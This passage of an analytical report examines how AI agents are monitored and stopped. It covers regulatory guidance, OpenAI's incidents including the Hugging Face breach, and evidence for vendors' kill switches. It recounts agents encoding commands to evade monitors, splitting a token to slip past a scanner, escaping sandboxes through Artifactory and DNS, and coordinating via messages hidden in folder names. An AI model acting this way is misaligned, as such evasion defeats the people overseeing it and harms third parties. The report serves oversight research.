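| Listed in Annex III | Recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product under EU safety law (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

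A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is covered by the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't count on another delay.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but a coding agent that maintains a car rental database probably would not, even though it can delete the data in seconds.

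### The NIST–NSA–CISA guide

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guide's ten practices in five stages.

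| Stage | Practices | Steps that bear on stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1–2 | Build ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and run drills |
| Detect | 3–4 | Define what each agent may do, monitor it at several layers and test the monitors |
| Respond | 5–6 | Preserve evidence, shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7 | Check that monitoring and shutdown work before restarting |
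| Report | 8–10 | Inform affected parties and the government, and share lessons publicly |

Under the guide, software should stop affected runs automatically, but runs should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Whether to pause similar agents depends on how serious the incident is, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says operators should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

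Before restarting, the operator should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's trajectory. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make similar behaviour harder to detect.

The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although it says it may also apply to those that deploy them. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the operator's limits. National Law Review explains that an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed, so following them would not by itself be a control incident. The distinction may help investigators, but it's of little use to someone deciding whether to stop an agent, who may not yet know whether it has read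 a malicious message.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, objects that the organisations hit by laboratories' agents in recent months were not training or evaluating such agents. It also criticises NIST's guide for leaving identities and access tokens out of the layers it tells operators to monitor. This omission matters because a laboratory can shut down its agent and revoke the credentials it controls, but any token the agent obtained from another company stays valid until that company revokes it.

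In May 2026, CISA (2026) published separate guidance for companies that use agents, jointly with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. As quoted by TinyFish, it advises companies to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Reversibility doesn't always change when a company should stop an agent. If backups and quick restarts cut both C and L to a tenth, the threshold is still about 1%, but each wrong decision costs a tenth as much.

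## How well have AI laboratories supervised their own agents?

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its agents breaking their limits, and outside researchers have examined one of the incidents and part of the monitoring system. Whether the behaviour was detected, whether anyone intervened and how the incident ended need to be judged separately, because staff can overlook or dismiss a correct alarm, and an attack can end for reasons unrelated to supervision.

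### OpenAI's coding-agent monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents that its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time. It received everything the agent had read and done, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor reviewed the agents' work after the fact, so it could not block an action or pause an agent.

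OpenAI reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is few enough for people to read them all, and it works out to one alert per 20,000 trajectories if the total was 20 million. Some agents encoded their commands to evade monitors. Others used copies of themselves to bypass a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent that had received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times began to answer with instructions to delete the user's login keys, which OpenAI attributed to extreme confusion. OpenAI found no sabotage, sandbagging or scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of the model's own).

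So few alerts could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI's evidence on this point was that the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported independently, along with others nobody had reported. If employees came across misbehaviour at random, this would suggest a recall close to 100%. But employees report what they notice, and misbehaviour that a busy programmer notices is probably also easy for a monitor to spot. An agent that concealed its actions could escape both the employees and the monitor without lowering the recall measured this way.

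Using a model to monitor copies of itself adds another risk, because whatever causes the agent to misbehave might also cause the monitor to excuse the misbehavior. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system said that several monitors, some of them older models, review each trajectory.

### A model that kept looking for a way out

The internal model for long tasks that OpenAI described in July was harder to supervise. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

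In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post the results only to Slack. The public benchmark it was working on asks people to post results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI closed the posting quickly but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The harm was slight, since the method was a real improvement.

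In another session, a scanner detected an access token in the agent's code and blocked the agent. The agent split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran, so the full token never appeared in the text that the scanner checked. The agent wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like these, though it doesn't say how long it took to discover any of them. It then built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. Unlike the March monitor, this one can intervene by pausing the session and alerting the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

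To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples of the misses:

- The agent started a second coding agent with its safety restrictions switched off, although it could have done the job with them on.
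- It logged into other running machines in its owner's part of the system without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.
- It issued a command to kill every process that it had the rights to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran.

The last example is low severity only if severity means the damage done. The monitor missed a destructive command, and it was only by luck that the command did no harm.

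Replay also has weaknesses as a test. OpenAI acknowledges that the old misbehaviour may not recur, because a model's behaviour varies between runs and the original environments could be rebuilt only imperfectly. If a replay raises no alarm, the agent may simply have behaved well this time. Running the monitor over the saved transcripts would avoid this problem, but it couldn't show what the agent would do after an intervention. Both methods cover only failures that OpenAI already knew about and had used to build the safeguards. OpenAI does not report the number of replays or a false positive rate, though it says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

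OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, its staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during evaluations.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a secret string, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that did have access. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used Artifactory to leave each other notes and found ways to make it send requests to the internet for them.

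OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had three warnings before the breach and two more signs after it.

| Date | What came to light | Source | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A port sweep (an automated search for open network connections) | Security monitoring tool | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
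| 5 July | An unauthorised Artifactory account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in | Monitoring alert after Artifactory failed | Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 16 July | An attack on Hugging Face by an unidentified AI agent | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

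According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems more serious. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the responders established that an evaluation was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but the run continued. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know that the message board existed. One possible explanation is that a port sweep doesn't look alarming when it comes from a test of hacking skills.

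The response on 5 July was firmer. Staff closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and rebuilding the server happened to wipe the message board. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they had started a new board, hiding messages in folder names.

### What the agents did, and what stopped them

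METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the main board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

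At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 they first ran a command on one. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes any decision by OpenAI's staff that ended the attack.

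OpenAI's next alarm came more than eight days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, which agents had since begun attacking, rather than Hugging Face.

METR's investigation supports much of this account, but it was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than they could read, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR was free to say whether important material was missing. The investigation did not set out to check the claims in OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for the earlier warnings and the events of 19 July. OpenAI had little reason to invent them, since they reflect badly on it.

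### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The technical report gives times for both the alarm and the response on 19 July, so readers can trace the consequences of the delay in intervening.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The security tool flags unusual use of credentials |
| 14:43 | Agents steal more credentials and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine that hosts Artifactory |
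| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | Staff delete the administrator account |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that can log in to the system monitoring it could become much harder to stop.

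Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI introduced in August, staff paged at 12:03 would have had to rule out a real problem by 12:33 or pause the activity. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff have to know what to pause, and they linked the alarm to ExploitGym only later. Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds once someone has identified it, so it would have made little difference while staff were still looking for the source.

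Stopping the runs was only the first step in containment. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. On 23 July, staff reported shutting down every workload that used the main model's family, but six days later they found another version still in use.

### Would the newer monitoring have given a day's warning?

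Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its monitoring as of late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

For that to be true, the alert would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents found the batch of Hugging Face credentials that they shared on the board only at 09:41 that morning, so the monitor would have had to respond to the message board or the escape from the sandbox rather than to the attack itself. The new board appeared at 16:01 on 8 July, more than 60 hours before the breach. OpenAI would have had ample time to stop the runs even if it had needed the full 30 minutes to issue the alert and another 30 to decide.

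Given METR's findings, a monitor would probably have noticed something. The agents wrote excitedly about the board. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Some agents that refused to take part also described what they had found, which would have been as useful to a monitor as an admission from a participant. One of them wrote that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

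The number of agents helps too. Suppose a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent that used the board, and that these chances were independent. The probability that it would flag at least one of the first 50 is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The calculation shows how a monitor that is poor at judging individual agents can still discover a large conspiracy among them. The chances are not independent in practice, though, because a monitor that mistook the board for an authorised tool would probably make the same mistake every time.

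The claim still has weaknesses. OpenAI says it used what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour involved. It doesn't say whether the deployed system it refers to includes those improvements. If it does, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to detect, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

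OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. The evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to hack something. If there were 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have had 300 false alarms. At ten minutes each, clearing them would have taken 50 hours, most of the time available. A monitor that grouped similar alarms could have cut this considerably.

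METR found that some agents had also made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for instance by running a different command from the one shown. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors receive, though the two findings may concern different records. OpenAI also found that the models were very open in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer, so a monitor that could read the reasoning would have had an advantage over one that saw only the commands.

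The biggest doubt is whether a page would have led anyone to stop the runs. On 27 June, an alarm reached the right people, who understood what was happening and left the evaluation running. The August rule would probably have forced a different decision, because they could not have shown that the alarm was false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, and someone or something must first classify the alert as severe. OpenAI's claim is convincing about the alarm, but much less so about whether Hugging Face would have escaped the attack.

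OpenAI ran two other tests after the event. In the first, it applied Codex's auto-review to some of the recorded runs. Auto-review uses a second model to check tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary results, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. It is more useful than paging security staff because it can block an action before it happens. In the second test, OpenAI gave models the harness and instructions that its customers' agents use, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. That result concerns prevention, and it comes from a new evaluation that OpenAI designed itself.

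OpenAI had a reason to leave out safeguards that change how the models behave, because it wanted to measure what they could do without them. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads transcripts, which could have run during the evaluations without affecting the scores unless someone acted on an alarm.

### The escape in September

By September, OpenAI was monitoring this kind of work. It says its monitors detected the model that had reached an outside chatbot through DNS within 15 minutes. OpenAI then paused training for the second time in two months.

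Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on the response in July, when agents had used the new message board for almost 11 days before OpenAI's alarm went off. Most of the improvement probably comes from having a monitor running at all. Both figures come from OpenAI. We also can't tell from one success how many escapes the monitors miss, and an escape that no monitor flags and no victim reports would not appear in the record.

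The detection also came after the model had contacted an outside chatbot. If the same route had let the model send out confidential data, 15 minutes might have been too long. The isolation had failed again less than three months after the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI was still relying on its monitors to catch what its sandboxes did not block.

The pause that followed was much broader than stopping one run. It makes sense if the same weakness could affect other models, since stopping only the run where it was found would leave the rest exposed. But a laboratory can't practically stop all its training every time a monitor finds an escape. The disruption gives it a strong incentive to fix the isolation, and perhaps also to define an escape more narrowly.

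### How much of the traffic was under supervision?

Even a good monitor can't help with agents it doesn't cover, as the July breach showed. In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a much lower figure from a review of OpenAI's monitoring system. According to CNA, they estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring for models at or above the level of GPT-5.5.

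The two figures measure different things:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 99.9% | 75% to 94% |
| Traffic counted | Internal coding agents | Internal agents on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| What counts as covered | OpenAI said it monitored the traffic | The traffic was eligible for monitoring |
| Period | March 2026 | Up to 21 July 2026 |

Both could be correct. If coding agents produced 80% of an AI company's internal traffic, and the company monitored 99.9% of that and none of the rest, its overall coverage would be about 80%, well within METR and Redwood's range. Coverage may also have changed between March and July as staff began to use newer models in new ways. In August, OpenAI made the more modest claim that before the incident it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use.

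"Eligible" is also a weaker word than "monitored", because a system can fail to review traffic that it is supposed to review. And even a perfect record of reviewing eligible traffic would leave the monitor's own errors. If misbehaviour were spread evenly across all traffic, the share that the system caught would be

share caught = coverage × recall

Monitors with 90% recall and 75% to 94% coverage would catch between 68% and 85% of misbehaviour if it were spread evenly across traffic, but in practice it isn't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all in evaluations that the monitors did not cover, so coverage elsewhere did not help detect them. A company that wants to improve its coverage should begin with the agents that could do the most damage, even if they account for little of its traffic.

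The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review the system. The two worked at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

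The review is the strongest outside evidence on how OpenAI supervises its agents, but the public can see only a small part of it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and METR and Redwood published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms for its Hugging Face investigation.

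The estimate also describes a system that OpenAI was already expanding during the review, so it neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's statement in November that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. An outside team could test that statement with fairly little effort by starting harmless agents in many parts of the company and checking how many show up in the monitoring system.

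### Evidence beyond OpenAI

OpenAI's openness about its failures shouldn't count as evidence that it supervises its agents worse than other laboratories do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses models and information shared by participating AI companies to assess whether their internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. It made this assessment before the Hugging Face breach, and was not reporting that a rogue deployment had happened.

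OpenAI's accounts of these incidents don't include a miss rate, but Anthropic has published one for auto mode, which missed 17% of real cases of agents overstepping. All of those cases had already been discovered, so the miss rate for well-hidden misbehaviour could be higher.

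## What shows that the platforms companies buy work?

Few vendors of agent supervision platforms publish a miss rate, let alone one as high as Anthropic's 17%, so customers mostly have to judge the products from demonstrations, datasheets and surveys. A convincing test would measure five things, but vendors can offer a weaker figure in place of each.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Weaker figure |
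|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Record all of an agent's actions from outside and count how many the control checked | Number of applications or models supported |
| Recall and false positives | Run the control on realistic work that contains known violations | Recall alone |
| Time to containment | Start the clock at the violation and stop it when the agent's last effect ends | Time from the stop order |
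| Harm prevented | Run the same tasks with and without the control | Number of alerts or blocked requests |
| Work interrupted | Count the legitimate tasks that fail or stall because of the control | Share of single actions wrongly blocked |

The first three multiply:

share of violations stopped in time = coverage × recall × share of detected violations contained in time

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate for a platform that stops 36% of all violations. This would happen if the platform checked 80% of an agent's actions, recognised 90% of the violations among them and contained half of the violations it recognised in time.

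### How many actions does the control check?

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage directly in *guardscope*. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a file the harness itself writes or a job handed to the server's scheduler. They then tested several controls with 15 fixed actions. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (used as a gateway), the open-source agentgateway and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on the controls' own logs.

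Before each run, the test software sent one action that the control had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it. Buyers could run the same check, since some products start in a mode that only raises alerts.

| Type of action | Harness permissions plus Microsoft's gateway | ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (7) | All checked | None checked |
| Direct network use, new processes, file writes and access to credentials (8) | None checked | 7 checked |

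So a company that used both the harness's own permission system and a gateway would still have left 8 of the 15 actions unchecked. The gateway gave the company more information about tool calls but didn't cover any other kind of action. ActPlane did almost the reverse, checking 7 of the 8 actions that the other setup missed. The action that neither checked was a message sent over UDP, a basic network protocol. That gap could matter, because DNS lookups normally use UDP, and an OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through DNS in September.

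In another run, a network block stopped both direct network actions. In theory, harness permissions, ActPlane and a network block would together deal with all 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not test that combination. They also classified existing systems by position and found that most were in positions with narrow coverage.

The researchers chose the mix of actions, so the figure of eight out of 15 doesn't estimate how much a real agent does unchecked. An agent that mainly uses remote tools would have a much larger share of its actions checked. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. The software replayed the same actions every time, without a language model. The study measured only whether a control examined an action, so a gateway that checked every deletion and approved them all would get a perfect score.

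### Does the alarm come in time?

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested when monitors raise the alarm. They had language models write 9,429 runs of coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incident. Reviewers marked the step at which each rogue agent first went beyond its task. An alarm counted as early if it came at that step or within the next three:

early intervention rate = rogue runs with an early first alarm / rogue runs with any alarm

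A guardrail with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but its early intervention rate was 23%, about the same as random timing (24%). Together, these rates mean that about 20% of rogue runs got a timely alarm. More than three-quarters of the guardrail's alarms went off before the agent had done anything wrong. The best early intervention rate was 89%, from a detector that evaluates the meaning of a step.

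The measure is somewhat strict on the guardrail, because an automatic stop before the violation would have prevented it. But that would have been an accident, and a pattern that matches harmless code would also stop agents that were doing nothing wrong. The measure is also lenient in one way, because three steps are about a quarter of an average run in this collection, and the PocketOS agent needed only one step to delete the database.

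Felicia and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time supervision. A rule that holds every request to delete a storage volume, for example, doesn't have to recognise when an agent goes rogue. They also acknowledge that their runs were cleaner than real logs, and 8.1% of the runs in the main test set were rogue, probably far more than most companies would see.

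Detection is also only part of the delay. *AIR* (2026) describes a research system for handling incidents involving agents and times three stages separately: confirming an incident after a rule fires, containing and repairing the damage, and writing a new rule to prevent a repeat. Confirmation took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work. A vendor that quoted only the confirmation time would make the response look much faster than it is. The three times also exclude the period between the violation and the rule firing.

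### How much harm does it prevent, and at what cost?

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing harm with lost work. It tests agents using real tools in an isolated environment with test inboxes, web pages and financial accounts. It scores separately whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent noticed the danger and whether it finished the task. With separate scores, a buyer can see both how much harm a defence prevents and how many tasks it leaves unfinished. For example, a defence might cut unsafe outcomes from 10% to 5% but also reduce the share of tasks the agent finishes from 95% to 85%.

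A vendor could truthfully report that 95% of outcomes were safe with the defence and leave out that 90% were safe without it. Lost work might also matter more in a company than in this test. Every task in AgentCanary carries some risk, unlike most office tasks, so a defence that also interferes with ordinary tasks would have far less harm to prevent in an office.

A control can also look effective simply because it blocks most of what an agent tries to do, which would make it impractical to use. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a test in which a small language model judged each tool call before it ran. The model achieved its result only by blocking 78% of all the calls the agent proposed, and 91% of those in banking tasks.

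The same test shows why recorded runs aren't enough to measure how much harm a control prevents. In five pairs of runs, an attack succeeded only with the control in place, because blocking one action led the agent to take others that resulted in a different attack. These cases were a small minority, but a test that replays recordings would miss them. The agent was a small model running locally, so the rates may not hold for stronger models.

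None of these studies tested a commercial kill switch. Among products that companies can buy, Claude Code's auto mode probably has the most complete published test results. They include a miss rate, a false alarm rate, a comparison with human approval and a separate stress test in which it did badly. But auto mode supervises only one coding agent, so a company that wants to supervise agents from several suppliers can't assume that another product would do as well.

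### Vendors' figures

The security vendor WitnessAI advertises a true positive rate of 99.3% for its "employee AI guardrails", which control how a company's staff use AI. Help Net Security's *WitnessAI Agentic Control secures AI agents, tools, and MCP server access* includes the figure in its coverage of a new product that limits the tools agents may use. The figure is not evidence that the new product recognises or stops harmful actions by agents.

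It is also hard to tell what WitnessAI tested. WitnessAI's August datasheet, *Witness Protect* (2025), gives the same 99.3% for "model protection", and the company's website claims a "97% attack prevention rate". None of these claims comes with a false positive rate, the number of cases or a description of the test data. The false positive rate matters because a filter that flagged every message would have a true positive rate of 100%. If WitnessAI's filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, a company whose staff send 100,000 of them daily would have 1,000 needless interruptions a day.

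NeuralTrust, another vendor, has published more evidence. It ran its own test of its jailbreak detector on 21,600 prompts in nine languages, half of them attacks. At one setting, the detector caught 91.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts. A buyer can use these rates to estimate the detector's precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, when attacks are rarer. The published precision is 97.8%, but if only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would be about 4%.

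NeuralTrust's figures still cover prompts, not actions. The company also discloses that it tested its detector for indirect injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) on data set aside from the detector's own training collection, so the detector may do better on that data than on attacks from elsewhere. This matters to buyers who run agents, because hidden instructions are a bigger danger to an agent that reads strangers' emails than to a chatbot that only answers its user.

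Comparisons between suppliers suggest that both kinds of error are common. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the prompt filters on several AI platforms. The filters often mistook harmless requests to review code for attacks, and they missed some harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play. Palo Alto Networks sells security products of its own, so it isn't neutral. But the false alarms should worry anyone who plans to put such a filter in front of a coding agent, since many of the agent's requests will involve code.

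### What companies do when an agent oversteps

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a survey of how companies manage their agents. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

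According to a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 11% of respondents said they automatically block an action when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% said the action requires human approval and 24% said it must be logged. The release omits the other 27% of answers. It also paraphrases the question, so it is unclear whether respondents were describing a written policy, a product setting or what usually happens.

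A requirement for approval is also active control if the action waits for the answer, so up to 49% of companies may be able to stop an agent before it oversteps, and the share that can't may be lower than 89%. However, 59% said their monitoring was largely periodic, and a check every few hours can't stop an action that takes a second. The survey also depends on what respondents know about their own systems. While 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82% had discovered an unknown one in the past year.

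These figures describe practice and don't show whether the 11% have fewer incidents than the 24%, which would be more useful to a buyer. How common incidents are is also uncertain. In this survey, 65% reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days earlier, the Alliance had published *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by a different vendor, Zenity. The figure there was 47%, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent scope violations expose runtime governance gaps in enterprises*. Different samples and different definitions of an incident could easily explain the gap.

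### Has a platform stopped an agent in time?

The most persuasive evidence would be a case from a real company showing when the violation occurred, when the agent was stopped and, from the affected system's records, what the agent had done by then. The published claims and customer statements for the products discussed here include no such case.

In CrowdStrike's announcement of its AI Kill Switch, Rick Orloff, the security chief at Everpure, says the switch gives his team "the final say" if an agent goes off course, but he doesn't mention an agent that it has stopped. WitnessAI's datasheet quotes an airline and a payments company, which both praise how much of their AI use they can now see. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases 'AI Kill Switch' to Shut Down Individual Agents* says its switch will halt a compromised agent "in seconds". Co-founder Jared Phipps gave IT Brew the example of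 a flight-scheduling agent that tries to order computers, which is easy to recognise as misbehaviour because it has nothing to do with the agent's job. The PocketOS agent's misbehaviour was harder to recognise, since managing cloud storage can be part of a coding agent's work.

The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that the products fail. CrowdStrike launched its switch only in November 2026, and few companies want to announce that their agent nearly wiped a database. Even when an agent is stopped successfully, it can be unclear what it would have done next. Still, OpenAI's account of 19 July shows that a company can publish a minute-by-minute record, even of a failure.

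A buyer can test a platform itself without waiting for a vendor to publish a case. The buyer can put a fake credential in a test copy of its systems, have an agent try to use the credential during otherwise normal work, and time how long the platform takes to stop the agent. Repeating this with different agents and routes would give the buyer its own figures for coverage, recall and time to containment, though only for the violations it thought to stage.

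### Mitiga and CrowdStrike on the value of a switch

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, argues that companies have been building agents without an off switch. He told CNBC that the switch will be an "incredibly important part" of running agents safely, The Indian Express reports. He compares it to an airbag, which a car needs even when everything else works as designed. CrowdStrike's case is partly commercial, because it expects companies to use agents on a large scale only if they are sure they will stay in control.

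Ariel Parnes of Mitiga accepts that a switch is useful, but he told Cybernews that having one doesn't help you know when to use it. He sees finding the right agent in time as the hard part.

Both can be right, depending on where a company loses time. Suppose a company takes two hours to notice a problem and identify the agent, and the switch cuts the time to stop that agent from ten minutes to ten seconds. Total exposure falls from 130 minutes to just over 120, or by about 8%. If a monitor identifies the agent in one minute, the same switch cuts exposure from 11 minutes to 70 seconds, or by almost 90%.

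The available surveys suggest that many companies are closer to the first situation. In the survey Zenity commissioned, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and responses could take hours or days. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) found that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, and that agents used shared service accounts in 43%. That survey had 228 respondents, and the Cloud Security Alliance says its sponsor, Aembit, helped write the questions. Aembit sells access control for software such as agents, so it gains from a finding that companies do this badly. But the finding fits what happened at OpenAI in July, when staff took hours to link an alarm to the evaluation that had caused it.

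CrowdStrike could reply to Parnes that Falcon Guardian also finds agents and detects attacks on them, so customers are buying more than a switch. That is a fair answer if the detection works, but CrowdStrike's announcement of the switch gives no recall, false positive rate or detection time.
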